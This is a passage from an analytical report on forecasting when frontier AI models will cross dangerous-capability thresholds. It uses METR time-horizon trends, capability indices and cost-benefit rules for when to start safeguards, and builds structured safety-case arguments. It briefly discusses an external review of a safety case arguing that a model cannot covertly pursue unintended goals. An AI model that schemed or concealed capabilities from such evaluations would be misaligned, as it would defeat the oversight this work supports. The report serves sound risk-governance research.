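With a test every six months, the exponent is 12 ÷ 4 = 3 doublings, so the alert level is 8 hours. The 16-hour model is already well above that. If the doubling time is three months instead of four, the alert level should be 4 hours. Testing every three months, with the original doubling time, would raise the alert level from 8 hours to about 13. Outsiders cannot check whether a published alert level is low enough unless the doubling time and lead time are published with it.

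Google DeepMind calls the gap a "safety buffer" and says it may test more often or change its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer inadequate. It does not give the size of the buffer or the rate of progress that would make it inadequate. It also says it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the capability threshold, because it cannot always anticipate which will be appropriate. That is reasonable for a poorly understood risk, but a safeguard chosen then will be late by the full time it takes to build. The alert therefore helps only if the company starts building possible safeguards before the model reaches the threshold.

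*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes setting a buffer either in months or in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. METR's template similarly suggests a quick test at every doubling of effective compute. Unlike tests scheduled by calendar, tests scheduled by compute become more frequent when a company trains faster. This schedule still assumes that one doubling of compute will not take a model from clearly safe to over the threshold.

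The Code lets companies choose when to run these quick tests if they justify the choice. For its most capable models, a company must also update its report to the AI Office at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe. OpenAI's version of the first exception applies when capabilities have not "materially" changed, which lets OpenAI decide how much improvement is too little to report. OpenAI says it may run quick tests "from time to time", for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed. These tests would mostly follow a change, so they offer little protection against steady improvement between releases.

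The Code also requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, poor elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. Historical accuracy could be especially useful, because a company whose past tests underestimated its models by a factor of two should assume that the next tests may too.

### Turning a forecast into a start date

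Suppose a town council must decide each winter evening whether to grit the roads. Gritting costs £5,000 and prevents the damage from ice, which averages £50,000 on an icy night. The council should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 10%, because at 10% the expected damage is £5,000, which equals the cost of gritting.

A company can use the same calculation to decide when to start work on a safeguard. Let C be the loss from acting early, including engineers' time and inconvenience to legitimate users. Let H be the loss if the model crosses the threshold before the safeguard is ready, and p the probability that it will cross within the lead time. The expected loss from waiting is pH, so the company should start when pH > C, or equivalently when p > C/H.

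An invented forecast in the form of METR's template has a 10th percentile of 6 months, a 50th of 12 and a 90th of 24. The safeguard has a lead time of 9 months. Nine months is halfway between the first two percentiles, so linear interpolation gives a probability p of about 30% that the threshold is crossed within the lead time. The start date then depends on C/H.

| C/H | When the chance of a crossing reaches C/H | When to start |
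|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 months from now | Now, already 3 months late |
| 0.3 | 9 months from now | Now |
| 0.5 | 12 months from now | In about 3 months |
| 0.9 | 24 months from now | In about 15 months |

At a ratio of 0.1, the company starts now because 30% is well above 10%. At 0.5, it waits about three months, until the 50% date is nine months away. This assumes that the forecast does not change. If three months pass without a crossing, the chance of one in the following nine months is slightly below 50%, so the company would wait closer to four months. A surprising test result could have a much larger effect. If it halved all three percentiles, p would rise to about 70% and the company should start at once.

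Gritting a road takes effect the same night, but a safeguard can take months to build. If it takes nine months and work starts today, it will not be ready for a crossing in month five. The simple rule still counts that crossing as a reason to start, although starting today would only shorten the time without protection.

A more exact rule compares starting now with starting a month from now. In the example, a month's delay means the safeguard is ready in month 10 instead of month 9, which raises the chance of being caught unprepared by nearly 7 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile only if it saves more than about 0.07H. If C is half of H and a month's delay saves a tenth of C, the saving is 0.05H, so the company should start now, although under the simple rule it could have waited three months.

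Companies can also divide the work, since the Code allows them to introduce security measures in stages as models become more capable. If some inexpensive design work would cut the lead time from nine months to six, p would fall from 30% to 10%, and at a ratio of 0.5 the company could put off the expensive part for six months instead of three. The design work could therefore be worth doing before the full safeguard is.

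### Why the ratio is a value judgement

Evidence can support the percentiles and the lead time, and it can help to estimate C and H. But somebody still has to decide how much expense and inconvenience to accept to avoid a given harm, and whose losses to count.

The company pays most of the cost of starting early (C), while much of the harm from being caught unprepared (H) would fall on people outside the company. Suppose an early start costs €10 million, and being caught unprepared would cost the company €20 million in lost sales and society as a whole, including the company, €100 million. The company's ratio C/H is 0.5, so with the forecast above it waits three months. Society's ratio is 0.1, so the work should have begun three months ago. The company and its critics could therefore agree on the forecast and still disagree by six months about when to start.

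H also depends on what an unprepared company does next. Under the Code, it must not go ahead with a model until the risks are acceptable. If the company complies, the main consequence would be a delayed release, although somebody could still steal the model or misuse it internally. If it releases the model anyway, more of the harm falls on others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published frameworks of 12 companies and found that most lacked clear, binding commitments to halt development if safeguards proved insufficient.

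The 2020 proposal for COVID-19 models would put C/H in the policy argument and the percentiles in the scientific one. Keeping them apart also protects the forecast. A forecaster worried about the harm may be tempted to move the 10th percentile earlier to make sure the company acts. A critic might then produce good evidence for a later date, and the company would delay the safeguard even though nobody had discussed whether the risk was worth taking. A safety buffer of unexplained size creates the same problem, because readers cannot tell how much of it reflects doubt about the pace of progress and how much caution about the harm.

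Companies have published little that would help an outsider estimate their C/H. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies they reviewed expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented how it set that level. They note that an explicit level would also make it easier to notice if a company weakened its standards. Their review covers what companies wrote, so some may have done this work in private.

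### When the harm is disputed or has no limit

Anterola and colleagues show how hard it is to estimate H, even for cyberattacks, where the data are relatively good. They calculate the expected harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the average harm from a success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. The result also depends on how the company releases the model. Limiting access to vetted users exposes the public to less harm than open access. Letting anyone download the model may expose the public to more harm than either, because users can remove the safeguards.

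One estimate of the total harm from cybercrime without AI is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Suppose that an unprotected model would add 0.1% to that harm for three months, and that starting the safeguard early costs $50 million (C). The 0.1% is invented, but the example shows how uncertainty about harm can change the decision even when the forecast and lead time stay the same as before. At the central estimate, the added harm (H) is $125 million and C/H is 0.4, so the company waits about six weeks. At the top of the interval, H is $250 million and C/H is 0.2, so the company starts the safeguard now. At the bottom, H is $25 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the company never starts it.

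Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too limited to support a numerical estimate. They base their threshold for automated AI research on the observed pace of AI progress, without estimating expected harm. Neither case provides a value of H to use in the rule.

The rule also stops being useful if H is infinite, as some people would argue for human extinction. C/H is then zero, and any chance of a crossing justifies starting immediately. The same reasoning applies to every other safeguard against a harm of that size, so a company with a limited budget couldn't use the rule to decide which to build first. A very large but finite H causes a similar problem, because the number chosen largely determines the answer.

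A company could instead set a maximum acceptable probability directly. One such limit, which METR's template quotes from another framework, is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A company could likewise decide to keep its chance of being caught unprepared below 1%. This is still a value judgement, but it does not require anyone to put a price on a catastrophe. The company would then need to know the date by which the chance of a crossing reaches 1%. METR's template has no blank for that date, and the 10th percentile is little help in estimating it, because such an early crossing would probably come from a sudden advance that the past trend does not show.

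## Calculating when a capability threshold will be crossed

To replace the invented percentiles with real ones, a company needs an indicator with a long enough record to extrapolate. The best known such indicator is METR's time horizon, which covers models going back to 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it to express a model's ability in familiar units of human working time.

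### From timed people to a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as quickly as they can, and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The people doing the tasks don't know the background, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

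*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts at each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human completion times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

The models then attempt the same tasks. METR gives each model tools and software that lets it work through a task step by step. Before the main test, METR adjusts this set-up on a small group of separate tasks to get the model's best performance. In the main test, the model attempts each task six times and a program scores the results. Staff check suspicious runs in case the model passed without doing the work.

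For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t. The number α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success, p ÷ (1 − p) is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the time horizon is 2^(α ÷ β).

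GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% time horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points determine the whole curve relating task length to the chance of success. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%, so GPT-5 has about a 36% chance of succeeding at a task twice as long as its 50% time horizon and a 26% chance at an eight-hour task.

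These percentages are averages over many tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From a trend to a crossing date

The next step is to plot each model's time horizon against its release date, using a vertical scale on which every doubling takes up the same height. If the points fall along a straight line, time horizons are growing exponentially, and the line's slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for the best models since 2019.

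If the line holds, a horizon of H grows to H × 2^(t ÷ D) after a time t, where D is the doubling time. Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for t gives the formula for the crossing date:

time to crossing = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current horizon)

The number of doublings that remain is the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the model's current level. For the hypothetical company with a 64-hour threshold and a 16-hour model, log2(64 ÷ 16) gives two doublings, as before.

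A calculation with real figures needs a specific threshold. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that policymakers rethink their longer timelines once AI systems can complete multi-week software projects by themselves. A threshold of one working month, or 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year), is roughly that size.

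METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, reaching the 167-hour threshold takes log2(167 ÷ 40) = 2.06 doublings, so the crossing is about 7.4 months away.

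Counting from the day METR published gives a date of early July 2027. This is slightly late, because the trend uses release dates and GPT-6 Astra was released before METR published. The date should be earlier still for the EU's Code of Practice, which does not count from release.

### Which input moves the date most

An example from earlier in 2026 shows how much the answer depends on each input. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Suppose the best time horizon in March 2026 was 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and the doubling time was 105 days. The threshold is again a working month.

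| Change to the calculation | Doublings left | Days to crossing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 355 |
| Start at 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 451 |
| Start at 55 hours | 1.6 | 168 |
| Double the threshold to 334 hours | 4.4 | 460 |
| Require 80% success instead of 50% | 5.8 | 613 |
| Use a doubling time of 7 months | 3.4 | 721 |

The 80% row assumes the same gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons as for GPT-5, a factor of about 5.5.

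The crossing date depends most on the doubling time. A doubling time of seven months instead of 105 days adds about 108 days for each remaining doubling, which postpones the crossing by a year, from early 2027 to early 2028. An error in the starting horizon shifts the date by the same number of days however far away the threshold is. With a doubling time of 105 days, starting horizons of 8.5 and 55 hours give crossing dates 283 days apart.

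When the threshold is more than about six times the current horizon, the choice between these two doubling times therefore matters more than the uncertainty in the starting horizon. For closer thresholds, that uncertainty matters more. This is a problem for a company near its threshold, which most needs a precise measurement of its best model, because METR's measurements are least precise for the best models.

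The errors can also add up. If the true starting point is 8.5 hours and the doubling time is seven months, the crossing is 30 months away, about twice the upper end of the 168-to-451-day range. That range reflects only uncertainty about the starting point, so a company should not use its ends as a forecast's 10th and 90th percentiles.

Starting from the fitted line instead of the newest model's own result can reduce the error, because the line averages out some of the noise in individual measurements. The line is a poor starting point if faster progress has put the newest model far above it, because the forecaster would then be starting from a horizon that models have already passed.

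### Few long tasks and a ceiling

METR warns that the suite it introduced in January 2026 gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so the starting point in the table is already at the suite's limit.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains why METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is uncertain. METR's suite has far fewer very long tasks than short or medium ones, and the lengths of the long tasks are more often guesses. The 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than half the estimate to 5.5 times it. A test with few tasks that the model reliably fails can put a fairly firm lower limit on its time horizon, but only a loose upper one.

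Small choices in the analysis matter too. Metavert notes that METR first reported a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and corrected it to 12 in March 2026. At a doubling time of 105 days, that correction moves a crossing date by about a month.

The November update added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones. The longer tasks should raise the ceiling, although the times they would take people are METR's estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. An AI with a time horizon of a working week on tasks that a program can score may therefore have a much shorter one on work that depends on judgement, so a threshold has to specify which kind of work it covers.

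### How long tasks take people

Errors in the human task times carry over to the models' horizons. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, even when few people attempted it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with uncertainty in task length included, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, which would make a threshold crossing five to eight weeks earlier at a doubling time of 105 days.

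A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the crossing date by about 126 days. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every task is twice as long as METR estimates, all the horizons double and the slope stays the same.

If METR happened to give the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the measured trend would be slower than the real one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

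Some of these errors would cancel if the company defined its threshold using tasks from the same suite, but not if it defined the threshold as one working month in an ordinary office. If the threshold is "as hard as this 30-hour task", it does not matter whether the task really takes 30 hours or 60.

### Choosing the start of the trend

A forecaster must decide how far back to fit the line. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. For the 3.4 doublings in the example, those doubling times put the crossing 711, 626 or 457 days away. A longer period includes more models, so a single odd result affects the line less, but a shorter period is better if companies have changed how they train models.

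*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have since grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. It also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for results such as code that passes its tests. A company can quickly multiply its spending on this training while the amount is small, but doing so gets harder as the training takes up more of the budget. However, AI may be speeding up AI research itself. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration on an index of Anthropic's models.

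The forecaster also has to choose the shape of the trend. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a linear trend in hours or a hyperbolic one, which rises towards infinity at a definite date. METR also rejects a logistic trend, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

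The choice matters less for a near threshold than for a distant one. Suppose the first doubling takes 105 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 3.4 doublings then take 314 days instead of 355, a difference of about six weeks. But the same assumption implies infinitely many doublings within 1,050 days, so it should not be extended that far.

### Choosing a success rate

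Requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves the crossing date in the table back by 258 days, so a company needs to justify the rate it chooses. An attacker needs a reliable model if the first failure would alert the police, but may not if they can easily try many times. METR finds that the doubling time is about the same at 50% and 80%, so the choice mainly affects the starting point.

Retrying a task helps a model less than its 50% success rate suggests. If runs were independent, a model with a 50% chance of success on each would have an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an AI's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Many failures are therefore on tasks the model cannot do at all, so retrying would not help.

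METR does not report a 99% time horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A company whose threshold requires near-perfect reliability would have to find another indicator or extend the fitted curve well beyond what the tests support.

### A statistical re-analysis of METR's data

METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Their baseline is a version of METR's curve in which all the AIs share the same β. Their Model 1 replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of it:

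log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log2(t))

The function f is a smooth curve that can flatten out but never fall. It is the same for all the AIs, and its shape comes from the data.

Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty, which is f plus an adjustment for the task's family (a group of similar tasks) and another for the task itself. This approach comes from item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate pupils' ability and question difficulty together. Model 2 also accounts for the similarity between repeated runs, so ten identical failures don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

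To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. Both models did better than the baseline on all 12 accuracy measures. For most individual AIs the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from their combined results.

The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is not much harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The two jumps look the same on METR's chart because both are tenfold. The correction mostly affects GPT-4-era models and moves some of their horizons outside METR's original 95% intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the starting point of a forecast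 hardly changes.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their results matter more for extrapolating to longer tasks, because the longest tasks in their data take people about 30 hours, and f could be flat or steep beyond that. Suppose ability keeps growing at the same rate but, between 40 and 167 hours, difficulty rises only half as fast with each doubling of task length. The 7.4-month wait in the November example then falls to 3.7 months. If difficulty rises twice as fast, the wait is nearly 15 months. A forecaster who assumes a straight line beyond 30 hours should therefore state that assumption separately from the doubling time.

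After rescaling, Model 2's estimates of each AI's ability (α) also account for 99.6% of the variation in METR's published time horizons (R² = 0.996). Model 2's own time horizons match METR's less closely. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of the length of task an AI can complete. The chart is still useful for comparing AIs, but a threshold in hours depends on how ability is converted to hours.

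### Other ways to get a date

The main alternatives replace one set of assumptions with another.

| Method | What the forecaster uses | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The trend in task length at a fixed success rate | The doubling time lasts, and longer tasks keep getting harder at the same rate |
| Capability index | The trend in one score built from many benchmarks | One number describes ability well enough, and it keeps rising steadily |
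| Compute or release date | The past relationship between test scores and training compute or time | The relationship lasts, and any forecast of compute is right |
| Structured expert judgement | Percentiles from several experts | The experts judge their own uncertainty well and do not share a mistake |

### Capability indices

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, since early models score near zero and later ones get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join benchmarks together by using models that took several of them. Their formula is:

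score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. To interpret the units, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons and found that the horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58), with an R² of 0.85. At 0.55 units a year, the time horizon doubles about every four months.

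This gives a second estimate of when the time horizon will reach a working month. A time horizon of 167 hours corresponds to a capability of about 3.74. GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 in August 2025, which was 1.09 units lower. At 0.55 units a year, closing that gap would take almost exactly two years, so the crossing would come in August 2027. The interval for the annual rate gives a range from about March 2027 to January 2028, which does not allow for errors in the conversion to hours.

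An index has no fixed ceiling, because new benchmarks can extend it upwards. However, few models do well on the newest benchmarks at first, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. A single score also doesn't show what a model specialises in. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on images. If the company concentrates on code, its models could therefore cross a cyber threshold earlier than a general index predicts.

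The conversion to hours has also drawn criticism. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons converted from an index of this kind with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the latest rate. Some gap is expected because METR's tasks are tidier than office work. The gap doesn't make the index wrong as a measure of benchmark progress, but it is a good reason not to use converted hours for a threshold about real work.

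### Compute and release dates

The time-horizon and index forecasts above use the release date as a stand-in for everything that makes models better. A forecaster can instead relate test scores to training compute, then forecast how much compute the developer will use. Suppose the time horizon doubles whenever compute triples, and the company plans to triple its compute every five months. The time horizon would then grow from 40 hours to a working month in about 10 months. If a chip shortage slows each tripling to eight months, that growth would take more than 16 months.

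A company is well placed to use this method because it knows its own plans and can give a separate date for each. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because a decision maker cannot tell from a single probability what difference a decision would make. They also consider compute trends one of the more reliable inputs, because hardware economics drives them.

The method will give too late a date if better training techniques let a company do more with the same compute. A trend over release dates includes past improvements of that kind, but it assumes that both they and spending will continue at the same pace. Either method is unreliable when it relies on a single benchmark on which current models score close to zero. Ho and colleagues note that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the S-curve, and scores on a test of a dangerous ability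 that models do not yet have will not have reached it.

### Structured expert judgement

Experts can consider things that trends leave out, such as an unpublished training method or a test they think is misleading. In a structured process, an organiser asks several experts separately for their percentiles and reasons, lets them revise their answers after reading one another's, and combines the results by a rule chosen in advance. This is slower than asking one respected person, but it leaves a record of who disagreed and why.

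Experts' answers to broad questions about AI are unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that between two large surveys a year apart, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Rewording the same question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The field also has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show which experts deserve more weight. A particular indicator should be easier to forecast over the next year, because experts can start from recent data and nobody has to define human-level intelligence.

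Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast of that narrower kind in January 2026. The longest measured time horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because the trend might have sped up, and put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40. Counting from the release of the five-hour model in late November 2025, the forecasts of 15, 24 and 40 hours correspond to doubling times of about eight, six and four months, which a critic can compare with past doubling times. By March, Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

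These methods are not independent. Cotra started from METR's trend and adjusted it. The index reaches a working month in August 2027, close to the July date from METR's latest figures, but Ho and colleagues calibrated their conversion to hours on METR's earlier measurements. If METR's task lengths are all too short by the same factor, both dates are wrong in the same direction. The index is better evidence about the pace of progress, since most of its scores come from other benchmarks.

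## Writing the extrapolation as a structured argument

Anyone who relies on a crossing date in July 2027 also relies on METR's task lengths, a steady doubling time and several things the calculation leaves out. Habli and colleagues proposed a six-part structure for separating these kinds of dependencies in COVID-19 policy, and each part has an equivalent in a capability forecast.

| Part | COVID-19 policy | Capability forecast |
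|---|---|---|
| Scientific evidence | Simulated deaths and bed demand | The indicator series: each model's score and date |
| Scientific argument | Why the simulations support the advice | Why the past trend supports a range of future dates |
| Scientific conclusion | What each strategy would do | The range of crossing dates, with probabilities |
| Policy argument | How the government weighed health against other costs | How the company weighed an early start against being unprepared |
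| Policy decision | The government's strategy | The safeguard schedule |
| Confidence argument | Why readers can trust the program and its inputs | Why readers can trust the tests, the human task times and the fitted curve |

The entries in the first row differ in a way the table doesn't show. Report 9's evidence was already a prediction, produced by a simulation. An indicator series stops at the latest model, so the scientific argument has to include the extrapolation to future models. A confidence argument can show that the measurements of past models are sound, but sound measurements don't establish what the next models will do.

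### What a trend line leaves out

CovidSim models how the disease spreads, so the Imperial team could change the contact rates and run the program again to see what closing schools would do. A trend line has no comparable inputs to change. It doesn't include a company's training budget, for example, so the company can't use it to find out how much later it would cross a threshold if it halved that budget.

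*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems. It finds the method useful for describing results, but notes that the method offers no causal interpretation and does not model how an AI solves a problem. Fitting a second curve, in which success falls exponentially with human working time, gave a similar ranking of the models and similar time horizons. A good fit therefore does not show which curve, if either, reflects the real process.

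The trend line also has only two inputs, a starting level and a doubling time, while CovidSim has 940 parameters. Spending, chip supply, training methods and AI's own contribution to research must together keep the doubling time steady, but none of them appears in the formula, so the trend looks as if it assumes less than it does. Report 9 at least listed its 30% critical care figure as an input, where a critic could find it. Someone could check both of the trend's inputs and miss most of its assumptions, unless the forecaster has written them down separately.

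### A worked example

In the earlier example, the company's best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, with a doubling time of four months. On 1 January 2027 the company starts work on a safeguard with a lead time of six months, and it wants to keep training models in the meantime. A model crosses the company's cyberattack threshold if it takes over a replica of a well-defended company network, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. The indicator is the time horizon on automatically scored hacking challenges. The company believes that no model with a time horizon below 64 hours could take over the network.

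- Top claim: No model of ours will cross the threshold before 1 July 2027, with probability at least 90%.
  - Claim 1: The threshold is definite enough for us to recognise a crossing.
    - Evidence: A written test procedure, and a trial in which two teams applied it to the same model and reached the same verdict.
    - Assumption left over: The replica resembles the networks that attackers would target.
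    - Who could check: Security specialists from outside the company.
    - What would overturn it: Two competent teams disagree about whether a model has crossed.
  - Claim 2: The indicator tracks the dangerous ability, so no model will cross with a time horizon below 64 hours.
    - Evidence: Results for earlier models on both the hacking challenges and the replica network.
    - Assumption left over: The relationship will hold for stronger models.
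    - Who could check: An outside evaluator with its own test network.
    - What would overturn it: A model with a time horizon below 64 hours takes over the network in half of its attempts.
  - Claim 3: Our tests measured present models at full strength, and none has a time horizon above 16 hours.
    - Evidence: An elicitation report that covers instructions, software tools and extra training.
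    - Assumption left over: Nobody will find a much better way to use these models before July.
    - Who could check: An evaluator with permission to modify and retrain the models.
    - What would overturn it: Somebody gets a time horizon clearly above 16 hours from one of them.
  - Claim 4: The trend will continue until 1 July, or at least won't speed up to a doubling time below three months.
    - Evidence: The indicator series and the company's training plans.
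    - Assumption left over: No new training method, or help from AI in research, will speed up progress that much.
    - Who could check: A statistician for the trend, and an auditor with inside access for the plans.
    - What would overturn it: A new model scores above the level that a three-month doubling time allows.
  - Claim 5: The tests and the forecast include our unreleased models.
    - Evidence: A register of training runs that matches the company's computing records.
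    - Assumption left over: No team has built a stronger version outside the register.
    - Who could check: An auditor or regulator with access to both sets of records.
    - What would overturn it: An untested model turns up with a time horizon above 16 hours.

If all five claims are true, the top claim follows by arithmetic. Going from 16 hours to 64 takes two doublings, and at three months or more each, they cannot finish before 1 July. The argument still extrapolates in claims 2 and 4, which extend past experience to models that nobody has trained.

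The 90% has to cover doubt about all five claims. If each has a 2% chance of being false, the top claim has at least a 90% chance of being true. At 5% each, the company could guarantee only a 75% chance. A forecaster who takes the 90% from the spread of past doubling times has accounted for doubt about claim 4 and treated the other four as certain.

### Why the claims have this wording

Published safety cases have failed on the first claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A missing definition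 is a bigger problem in a forecast, because the company could choose one after seeing what its new model can do.

The danger for claim 2 is a model that can take over the network before its time horizon reaches 64 hours. If a model reaches 64 hours and still cannot do so, the company has only been too cautious. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes the usual hope that "precursor capabilities" will appear before dangerous ones and give warning, but concludes that evaluators cannot ensure this order. The company's own evidence is weak because none of its models has yet taken over the network in half of its attempts. It can compare how far earlier models got, but it has no example in which the time horizon rose first. An honest author might mark claim 2 as undeveloped, as Alden and colleagues did with the claim about cell clusters that nobody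 had measured.

Claim 3 covers what people may later do with the models that exist in January. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes improvements from outside the model, such as more computation while it works on a task or better software around it. A January model could therefore cross the threshold in May without any further training. The paper recommends forecasting the gap between a basic model and its enhanced version. Such a forecast would give the company some evidence for this claim's remaining assumption.

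For claim 4, the company might cite the continuity assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*: general ability will not jump sharply if inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. But the paper explicitly places no limit on progress per calendar month, because AI may accelerate the research. The assumption could hold even if the doubling time fell to two months, and the model would then cross the threshold in four months. The company therefore needs evidence about the pace of progress as well as its smoothness.

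A forecast that leaves out unreleased models can be wrong even if its trend is correct. If the company's best unreleased model is three months ahead of its best released one, the expected crossing moves from 1 September to 1 June, a month before the safeguard is ready. Outsiders cannot discover a model the company has not mentioned, even though they can recalculate a doubling time from public scores.

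*Declare and Justify* (2024) lists further assumptions behind forecasts of future models. One is that evaluators have tracked every relevant factor that will change between current and future models. Another is that future models won't have unexpected abilities that malicious people could exploit. The five claims do not cover the second assumption, because a new model might cause serious harm in a way that has nothing to do with taking over a company network. The example avoids this problem by limiting the top claim to one threshold, so the company cannot use it to argue that its next model will be safe in general.

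### Safety cases for models that already exist

Most published AI safety cases concern a system that the developer can test before deciding. In 2024, developers still relied largely on showing that their models were too weak to be dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an "inability argument" for cyberattacks. The developer identifies the easiest ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks that stand in for them, and shows that the model does too badly on those tasks to be dangerous. In the paper's example, the model must not raise a person without technical expertise to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

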